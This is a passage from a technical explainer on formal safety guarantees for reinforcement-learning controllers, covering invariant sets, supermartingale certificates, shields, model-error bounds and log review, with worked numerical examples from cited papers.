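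Related results predate the theorem. *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) studied absorbing sets, which the system leaves with probability zero. According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state in a closed and bounded safe set exactly when that set contains no absorbing set. In general, finding an absorbing set requires some knowledge of how likely the disturbances are. A robust invariant set depends only on the equations of motion and the range of the disturbances, so a designer can look for one without knowing how the disturbances are distributed.

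In Wu and colleagues' model, the controller is part of the equations of motion. A shield that switches abruptly between two controllers violates the theorem's continuity assumption, so a designer should apply the theorem to a continuous backup controller running alone. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) treats systems in which the controller is free to choose its actions. For a guarantee without a time limit, the safe set of such a system must contain a smaller set in which some choice of actions is certain to keep the system. If there is no such smaller set, no backup controller can provide the guarantee.

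### Proving that the system gets there

Wu and colleagues use their theorem to split the problem in two. Their program first computes a robust invariant set S. It then uses random samples of the disturbance to certify that the system reaches S safely within a limited number of steps. Once the system is in S, it can't leave, so no further proof is needed.

The certificate for reaching S is a function h of the state. It is zero or negative outside the safe set, and it must grow by a factor of at least γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches S. Suppose h starts at 1, γ is 1.1, and h can't exceed 2 outside S. After eight steps of growth, h would be at least 2.14, so the system must reach S within eight steps. It can't leave the safe set on the way, because h stays positive.

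Requiring this growth for every possible disturbance can be too strict, so the program requires it only for the sampled ones. The scenario bound from the section on random simulation, (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m), gives the number of samples, where m is now the number of coefficients in h plus one. With confidence 1 − δ, the growth condition then fails with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the system needs at most N steps to reach S, it follows that

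**P(safe forever) ≥ (1 − ε)ᴺ.**

With ε = 0.03 and N = 8, the bound is 78% whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a billion.

The confidence error counts only once because the program draws one batch of samples before the run and uses it to choose one function. If the batch is representative, the limit ε holds in all the certified states at once. Unlike a sampling shield, the program doesn't draw new samples later. The risk ε also stops accumulating when the system reaches S.

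In one example, the state is a point in a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where d is a random number between −1 and 1. The worst disturbance, d = 1, gives a factor of 0.9 + r², which pushes the point outward if r² is above 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore the inner disc with r² up to 0.1, which covers only 10% of the area. But d has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so it is almost always close to 0 and the worst case practically never happens.

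With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, for which the formula requires about 1,500 samples, the program took 179 seconds and certified 86.9% of the disc. The guaranteed probability of staying safe forever was 97% for states that need one step to reach the inner disc, 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. A point at distance 0.45 had a guarantee of 94%. An earlier method by the same group has no invariant set to aim for, so its guarantee is multiplied by 0.97 at every step of the run and falls below 5% after 100 steps.

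These guarantees are very conservative. Even a point at the edge of the disc leaves it at the next step only if d exceeds 0.357, which has a probability of roughly one in ten million. A designer can get a stronger guarantee with more samples. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the fifteen-step guarantee to 98.5%, but it requires about 46,000 samples, each of which adds a constraint to the optimisation.

Wu and colleagues tested nine systems, and in all of them the method certified more states than a worst-case analysis did. In the largest system, which had six variables, the invariant set covered 6.5% of the safe set. The method certified the whole safe set, but only 19% of it with a guarantee of at least 80%. The invariant set doesn't have to be the largest possible one. In a model of two competing species, replacing an invariant set that covered 66% of the safe set with one that covered 12% reduced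 the certified share only from 94% to 89%.

### A function that falls on average

The certificate that Žikelić and colleagues proposed in 2022, as an alternative to a shield's repeated tests, is a supermartingale certificate. For a required probability of success p, they look for a function V of the state with four properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. For p = 0.99, this level is 100.
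- Wherever V is at or below that level, its average value after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount, until the system reaches a target set.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, however long the game lasts.

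To prove it, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars. The average holding never exceeds 1 dollar. If the gambler reaches 100 dollars by step T with probability r, the average holding at step T is at least 100r dollars, so r is at most 1%. This is true for every T, so it is also true for an endless game. Likewise, a system whose V starts at 1 has at most a 1% probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

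The ship has such a certificate, V = e^(6 − 2x), where x is its distance from the shore in kilometres. V is 1 at the start and at least e⁶, or about 403, on the shore. Each hour, the outward motion multiplies V by e⁻² and the noise multiplies it by e² on average, so V stays the same on average. The probability that the ship is ever ashore is therefore at most 1/403, or 0.25%.

The risk doesn't accumulate here because V falls when the system returns to a safer state. ProbShield's guarantee for endless runs is based on the same principle, with the safety level in place of V.

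A certificate is still subject to the impossibility result. To prove safety with no time limit, the designer removes the target set and requires only that V not rise on average. On a closed and bounded state space, a continuous V has a minimum. Once V is at its minimum, it can't fall further and can't rise on average, so it stays there with probability one. A useful certificate therefore exists only if there is a set of safe states that the system never leaves.

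When there is a target set, the 2022 certificate proves that the system reaches it without becoming unsafe first. The certificate doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so the target should be a robust invariant set if safety has to last indefinitely.

### Allowing V to rise a little

The requirement that V never rise on average is hard to meet (Xue, 2024, *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*). Many certificates therefore allow the average to rise by up to a small amount c at each step. Steinhardt and Tedrake used an early variant for robots in *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*.

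For a run of T steps, add c to V for every step still to come. The sum starts at no more than 1 + cT and doesn't rise on average, so Ville's inequality gives

**P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ (1 + cT)/100.**

With c = 0.001, the bound is 1.1% after 100 steps, 11% after 10,000 and 100% after 99,000. At ten steps a second, it becomes useless in less than three hours.

For short runs, other inequalities can give much tighter bounds than Ville's. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* uses Freedman's inequality, which also accounts for how much the safety margin varies. Suppose the margin starts at 5, can't exceed 10 and doesn't fall on average. Ville's inequality then limits the risk to 50% for a run of any length. If the margin also has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 per step and never drops more than 1 below its expected value, Freedman's inequality limits the risk to 0.3% for 100 steps. For 10,000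 steps the limit is 88%, so Ville's inequality is better for long runs.

*Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches for continuous-time systems. One certificate shows that the risk after a certain time is negligible, and a finite-time method bounds the risk before then. The model stops when the system leaves a chosen region, so the guarantee covers only what happens inside that region.

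### What the certificates have achieved

Žikelić and colleagues train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for V. A verifier checks V on a grid of states, and any grid points where it fails go back into training. To cover the states between the grid points, the verifier requires a larger fall in V than the definition does. The extra amount is the grid spacing multiplied by

L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1),

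where the three L's limit how fast V, the next state and the policy's action can change. With L_V = 2, L_f = 1.5, L_π = 3 and a spacing of 0.01, V has to fall by at least 0.14 on average at every grid point. If the policy can change ten times as fast, the requirement rises to 0.95. Policies that react abruptly are therefore much harder to certify.

The table gives the highest certified probability of reaching the target safely. The simpler method trains a certificate only for reaching the target and then works out what that certificate implies about safety.

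| Task | Simpler method | Žikelić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System with two variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | Failed | 90.4% |

These are lower limits on the probability of success, so the policies may be safer. Even so, a 92% guarantee is too weak for a machine that operates near people.

In another test, Žikelić and colleagues started from policies with only a fifth of the usual initial training. When they kept the policy fixed and trained only V, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When they also let the policy change, they certified 96.7% for the two-variable system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. The method repairs policies better than it certifies existing ones, though the briefly trained policies may have been too unsafe to certify.

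Longer tasks need stronger certificates. If a task has ten parts, each with a 90% guarantee, the guarantee for the whole is only 35%. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate policy for each part and proves that the same kind of certificate gives a tighter bound than the 2022 theorem did. The paper tests this on a task where a system must move through nine rooms despite random disturbances.

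*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* extends the approach to continuous time. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cover a wider class of requirements on endless runs, including returning to a charging station again and again.

### Certificates compared with shields

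| | Sampling shield with constant ε and δ | Wu and colleagues' method | Supermartingale certificate from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for an endless run | None | At least (1 − ε)ᴺ, with confidence 1 − δ | At least p, if the target is a robust invariant set |
| What the designer must know about disturbances | How to simulate them | Their range, plus random samples | Their distribution |
| After retraining the policy | Still valid | Needs a new proof | Needs a new proof |
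| Checks during the run | Many simulations before each action | None | None |
| Effect of more state variables | Each simulation may take longer | The optimisation grows and needs more samples | The grid grows exponentially |

The last row is the main obstacle to using certificates on real robots. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that existing methods for discrete-time systems are mostly limited to a few dimensions because they divide up the state space and sometimes the noise. Better verification can help somewhat. Mathiesen and colleagues divided the state space more finely only where their bounds were loose, and certified 87% safety over a finite horizon for a vehicle model. A standard polynomial-based method either certified 0% or ran out of computing resources.

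All three methods need a model of the motion. The shield can use any simulator, even one whose equations nobody can analyse, whereas the verifier in the 2022 method needs a proven limit on how fast the next state can change. This advantage is limited because the shield also relies on an invariant set for its backup, and proving that set invariant takes the same kind of knowledge.

A certificate can be based on the backup controller instead of the learned policy. Suppose a function V never rises on average while the backup runs. A shield could approve an action only if V would not rise on average after it, and use the backup otherwise. V would then never rise on average, whichever controller acted. Ville's inequality would limit the risk of failure over an endless run, and engineers could retrain the learned policy without a new proof. However, the shield would have to calculate the average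 exactly or overestimate it. If it estimated the average from new samples at every step, the chance of at least one underestimate would again grow with the length of the run.

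## What happens when the model is wrong

Every guarantee so far applies to a machine that moves as its model predicts. Suppose the car from the earlier example brakes at 5 m/s² in the simulator but only at 4 m/s² on a wet road. From 20 m/s, the simulated car needs 40 metres to stop and the real one needs 50. With an obstacle 60 metres away, the shield lets the car hold its speed for one more second. The backup then brakes fully with 40 metres left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

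More simulations would not have prevented this. With 95% confidence, 59 successful recoveries show that the risk in the simulator is below 5%, and three million show that it is below one in a million. Both results apply only to the simulated brakes, and on the wet road the risk is 100% whatever the value of K.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure safety without some initial information about how the robot moves. But an error in the model does no harm if the simulated disturbances cover it. If the designer had let the simulated braking vary between 4 and 6 m/s², some of the simulated recoveries would have failed and the shield would probably have braked earlier.

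### How a small error grows with the horizon

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of a push to the left, 80% of no push and 10% of a push to the right, while the true chances are 12%, 80% and 8%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller number in each case, 10 + 80 + 8 = 98%, and the distance d is the remaining 2%.

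Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this overlap to follow the error through time. Suppose d is at most the same small number in every state and for every action:

1. The model and the real system start in the same state, so their overlap is 100%.
2. From any state, the two distributions over next states overlap by at least 1 − d. Each step therefore preserves at least that fraction of the existing overlap.
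3. After H steps, the overlap is at least (1 − d)ᴴ.

The probability of any event over H steps therefore differs between the model and reality by at most **1 − (1 − d)ᴴ, which is at most Hd**. This bound also applies to the probability that the system is ever unsafe, because the state can include a record of past failures. With d = 0.001 and H = 200, the bound is about 0.18, so a run with a 99% chance of staying safe in the model might have only an 81% chance in reality.

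No better formula exists without further assumptions. In an example like the one Lobel and Parr use, the modeled system stays in a safe state forever, while the real one falls into an unsafe state with probability d at each step. Simulations never fail, but the real system fails within H steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from better ways of fitting simulators, not from a tighter analysis of the gap.

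A designer should apply the bound once to the whole run, because applying it to each approval counts the same error many times. A recovery of 100 steps plus the approved action gives a gap of 9.6% per approval, and 200 of those add up to far more than 100%. For an endless run, even the single bound rises to 100%. A guarantee without a time limit therefore needs a different kind of assumption, such as that the real motion always stays within a given range.

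A distance of 0.001 is also very hard to achieve. If the noise on a cart's position is normally distributed and the model's average is slightly off, d stays below 0.001 only if the offset is less than 1/400 of the noise's standard deviation. An offset of a tenth of a standard deviation gives d = 0.04, which makes the bound useless after 200 steps.

Without any noise, the bound fails completely, because a model that is wrong by even a millimetre gives the true next state a probability of zero. Engineers then have to track the distance between the predicted and true states. If each step adds an error of 1 millimetre and increases the existing error by 10%, the total is 57 millimetres after 20 steps and 1.2 metres after 50. If the controller instead shrinks the existing error by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. A backup controller that pulls the system strongly towards rest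 therefore also limits the damage from a wrong model.

### A prior over the unknown parts

In an appendix, Bastani and colleagues extend their shield to machines whose motion depends on unknown parameters θ, such as the strength of the brakes. The designer supplies a prior, a probability distribution that describes what people know about θ before the run. The shield updates it during the run from the machine's observed motion.

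Each simulated recovery has to reflect a single value of θ, because real brakes that are weak at the start of a stop are usually weak until the end. If the simulator drew a new brake strength at every step, weak and strong braking would partly cancel out. The method therefore adds each simulated step to the history before drawing the next one, which has the same effect as drawing θ once and keeping it.

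θ can also be a whole function, namely the difference between the known model and the real motion. Its prior is then typically a Gaussian process, which gives this difference a mean and a standard deviation for every state and action.

The backup's set must stay invariant for every plausible θ. The designer chooses θ_max so that the size of θ exceeds it with probability at most ε′, then adds θ_max to the largest disturbance in the ball calculation. In the earlier one-variable example, the disturbance was at most 0.004 and no invariant ball existed for disturbances above 0.005, which leaves room for a model uncertainty of only 0.001. The stabilising controller and its ball stay fixed during the run, so new observations make the simulations more accurate but don't enlarge the invariant set.

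With probability at least 1 − δ over the test's random numbers, the theorem guarantees that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε − ε′. This covers a run of any length, but the probability is an average over all the machines that the prior describes. If the prior describes cars, and 5% of them have worn brakes and always crash while the rest never do, the average still satisfies a total limit of ε + ε′ = 5%, even though the guarantee doesn't protect the owner of a car with worn brakes. The prior can also be wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

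### Counting visits instead

RECREG's model-based mode needs no prior. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate each probability by counting: if an action led from one state to another in 30 of 100 visits, the estimate is 30%. To keep the error in the risk below ε′ over H steps, every estimated distribution must be within ε′/H of the true one. The number of visits grows with the inverse square of that distance, so their theorem requires on the order of

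**(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|S||A|/δ)**

visits to every pair of a state and an action, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

With H = 50 and ε′ = 0.01, (H/ε′)² is 25 million. For 100 states, that means 2.5 billion visits to each state-action pair, before the logarithm and constants. With four actions and δ = 0.01, the paper's explicit formula gives about 4 billion. The standard inequality behind the formula requires only about 1 billion, because the paper measures distance as half the summed differences but uses the constant for the full sum. Even at 1 billion visits per pair, a machine that makes ten decisions a second would need more than 1,200 years to visit all 400 pairs often enough.

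The example's ε′ is also too large for a long run. The shield subtracts ε′ from the permitted risk as a margin, so ε′ has to be smaller than the risk allowed at that step. If the risk is divided equally, at 0.025% per step, an ε′ of 0.01% would fit but would require 10,000 times as many visits as in the example.

One step of the proof needs repair. In the example with one safe and one unsafe state, a distance of ε′/H per step changes the risk by almost the full ε′, but the proof bounds the change from model error by ε′/2 and leaves the other half of ε′ for sampling error. The shield's margin still covers the larger change if the shield calculates risks exactly. If it estimates them by sampling, the designer should halve the permitted model error, which requires four times as many visits.

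Knowing which transitions are possible greatly reduces the number of visits needed. In the example, if each action can lead to only three known states, about 155 million visits per pair are enough, instead of 1 billion.

### Guarding against every model that fits the data

The visit-count theorem assumes that errors everywhere add up in the worst way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) calculates the worst case directly. It gives every transition probability an interval instead of a single estimate, and the shield must keep the risk within the limit for every model that fits the intervals. An error then matters only where it affects safety. For example, the exact odds of a robot slipping left or right make no difference in the middle of an empty room.

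Like ProbShield, the shield assigns a permitted risk to every possible next state, but the average of those risks must stay within the current limit even under the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits meets the required level of safety. The shield also permits every policy that is safe under all the models the intervals allow, provided the program computes the worst-case risks exactly.

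The intervals are wide when data are scarce. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and all the intervals must hold at once with 95% confidence. A transition that never occurred in 10 visits may still have a probability of up to 65%. The limit falls to 1.1% after 1,000 visits and 0.05% after 20,000, but it never reaches zero, so counting alone cannot rule out a transition. The designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, such as 1%. With that minimum, once the observed transitions are certain to account for more than 99% of the probability, no others are possible because any other would have a probability below 1%.

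Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two versions of each of three small tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built from single estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it but earned less reward until they had more data, and for one *Pac-Man* variant no shield could be built from the smallest samples. Each safety measurement covered only 15 episodes, and 15 safe episodes rule out only failure rates above about 18%. The failures of the single-estimate shields are therefore clearer evidence than the successes of the robust shields, whose main support is the proof.

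In these experiments, the samples came from a simulator of the task. If engineers also use simulator samples for a real robot, the intervals describe the simulator rather than the robot, and the wet-road problem occurs again.

### Narrowing the unknowns while the machine runs

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, put the unknown quantities into the safety proof as symbols. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

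(lower limit on θ) × B − (upper limit on φ).

The designer proves once, before the run, that the shield is safe for any correct limits on θ and φ. As measurements narrow these limits during the run, the shield becomes less cautious. For a train at 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s², the shield must reserve 57 metres for stopping if θ may be as low as 0.8 and φ as high as 0.5, but only 43 metres if the limits are 0.95 and 0.1.

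Every update based on noisy measurements carries a small risk of setting a false limit, and the shield subtracts this risk from a fixed total. When the total is used up, the shield stops updating the limits and the train can continue safely under the existing ones, so the guarantee covers runs of any length. Averaging readings makes each update more useful by reducing the margin it needs. With measurement noise of 0.5 m/s² and a permitted risk of one in a million, a single reading needs a margin of 2.4 m/s², while the average of 100 readings needs 0.24 m/s².

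The program must choose which readings to combine without using their values, and it must not reuse a reading in a later update. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable readings, and the stated risk would be wrong.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, agents without a shield crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in later tests. Agents with a shield never crashed in any setting. Narrowing the limits raised the average reward on the aircraft task from 4.5 to 6.6, just below the unshielded agents' 6.7. As with the water tank, the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software works.

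On a real train, the equation could be wrong, for instance if braking fades as the brakes heat up. The method also assumes that θ and φ stay constant during the run, and its limits on them can only tighten. If the rails get wet after those limits have narrowed to values that imply good braking, the shield will keep using them.

### Staying safe while gathering the data

The visit-count theorem requires many visits to every state and action, including pushing a pole outward when it is already close to falling. A working shield prevents such unsafe visits, so longer training won't supply them. Until the counts are high enough, the theorem provides no guarantee, and Goodall and Belardinelli note that a shield may wrongly let unsafe actions through early in learning. For a real machine, the missing data would have to come from accidents or a simulator.

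A safer approach is to start in a small region where the machine needs little knowledge to stay safe. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) assumes a backup controller that already keeps the machine safe when it starts from a known set of states, even though the rest of the model may be poor. The machine gathers its first data in those states. For a car, the backup could be a simple controller that holds it near the centre of its lane.

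At every step, the machine makes two plans that begin with the same action. One pursues the task or collects informative data, and the other returns to the known region. The machine takes the action only if the return plan stays safe for every motion within the model's error intervals. New data shrink the intervals, so the machine can gradually go further. It never visits states from which it can't return, and it doesn't need to know exactly which states those are.

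The safety guarantee depends on the error intervals being correct from the first step. Koller and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee this for arbitrary functions, so they assume the unknown part is smooth in a specific sense. A patch of ice breaks that assumption, because measurements on the dry road next to it can't be used to predict the grip on the ice. They also assume that the motion has no randomness. The parametric proofs have a simpler version of the same starting requirement, which is that the first limits on θ and φ must be correct. An engineer has to justify those limits with other evidence, such as brake tests.

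### What a reviewer should look for in the logs

A useful log records, for every step, the measured state, the proposed and executed actions, the model's prediction for the next state, and the time of each measurement and command. Subtracting the prediction from the next measured state gives the prediction error. Most violations of the assumptions leave a pattern in these errors:

| Assumption | Example of a failure | What the log shows |
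|---|---|---|
| Disturbances stay within a limit | A gust stronger than any in the model | An error above the limit, or the machine leaving the invariant set while the backup runs |
| Disturbances are as independent as in the simulations | Steady wind that the simulator treats as separate gusts | Errors with the same sign for many steps in a row |
| Sensors are accurate | An angle sensor with a constant offset | A pole that leans constantly while it and the cart are at rest |
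| Actions take effect on time | A slow computer or valve | Errors mainly after the command changes, which shrink if the reviewer shifts the commands by a step or two |
| The machine has not changed | Worn brakes or a heavier load | An average error that drifts over weeks or jumps after a repair, and stops that take longer than predicted |

If the sensors are sound, a single error above the limit disproves a bound on the disturbances. The absence of such errors is much weaker evidence that the bound holds. After a million steps without one, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next million steps would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

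Dependence between disturbances is harmless if the simulator reproduces it. If the simulator treats them as independent, recovery looks too easy, because the simulated disturbances partly cancel out, while real ones can keep pushing the system in the same direction.

A constant sensor error is the hardest to find because the predictions start from the same wrong readings and can look accurate. If the sensor reads 0.02 radians too low, the log shows a pole at 0.16 as 0.14, inside the limit of 0.15. Only an independent measurement, or a log that shows the pole at rest at an impossible lean, will reveal the error. Random sensor error is easier to handle because Bastani and colleagues' method can draw each simulation's starting state from a distribution of possible true states.

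The shield's computing time also adds a delay. The cart-pole's shield took 0.39 seconds per decision. A car at 20 m/s travels almost 8 metres in that time, so an equally slow shield for the car would have to predict where the car will be when the decision is ready.

Larger changes become visible sooner. If the average error shifts by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the shift is clear after about 900 independent steps, or 90 seconds at ten steps a second. A shift of 1/400 of the standard deviation, which corresponds to d = 0.001, takes about 1.4 million steps, or 40 hours. A reviewer can therefore detect large changes in a short test, but can't confirm that a model is accurate enough for a long horizon.

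Engineers can also test the backup without relying on the model. On a closed track with soft obstacles, they can hand control to the backup at random moments just after the shield approves an action, and let it finish the recovery. If 59 such trials all succeed, the real risk is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the formula the shield uses for its simulations. That figure is an average over the situations tested, so it can hide a few very dangerous ones. It also applies only while the machine and its surroundings stay the same.
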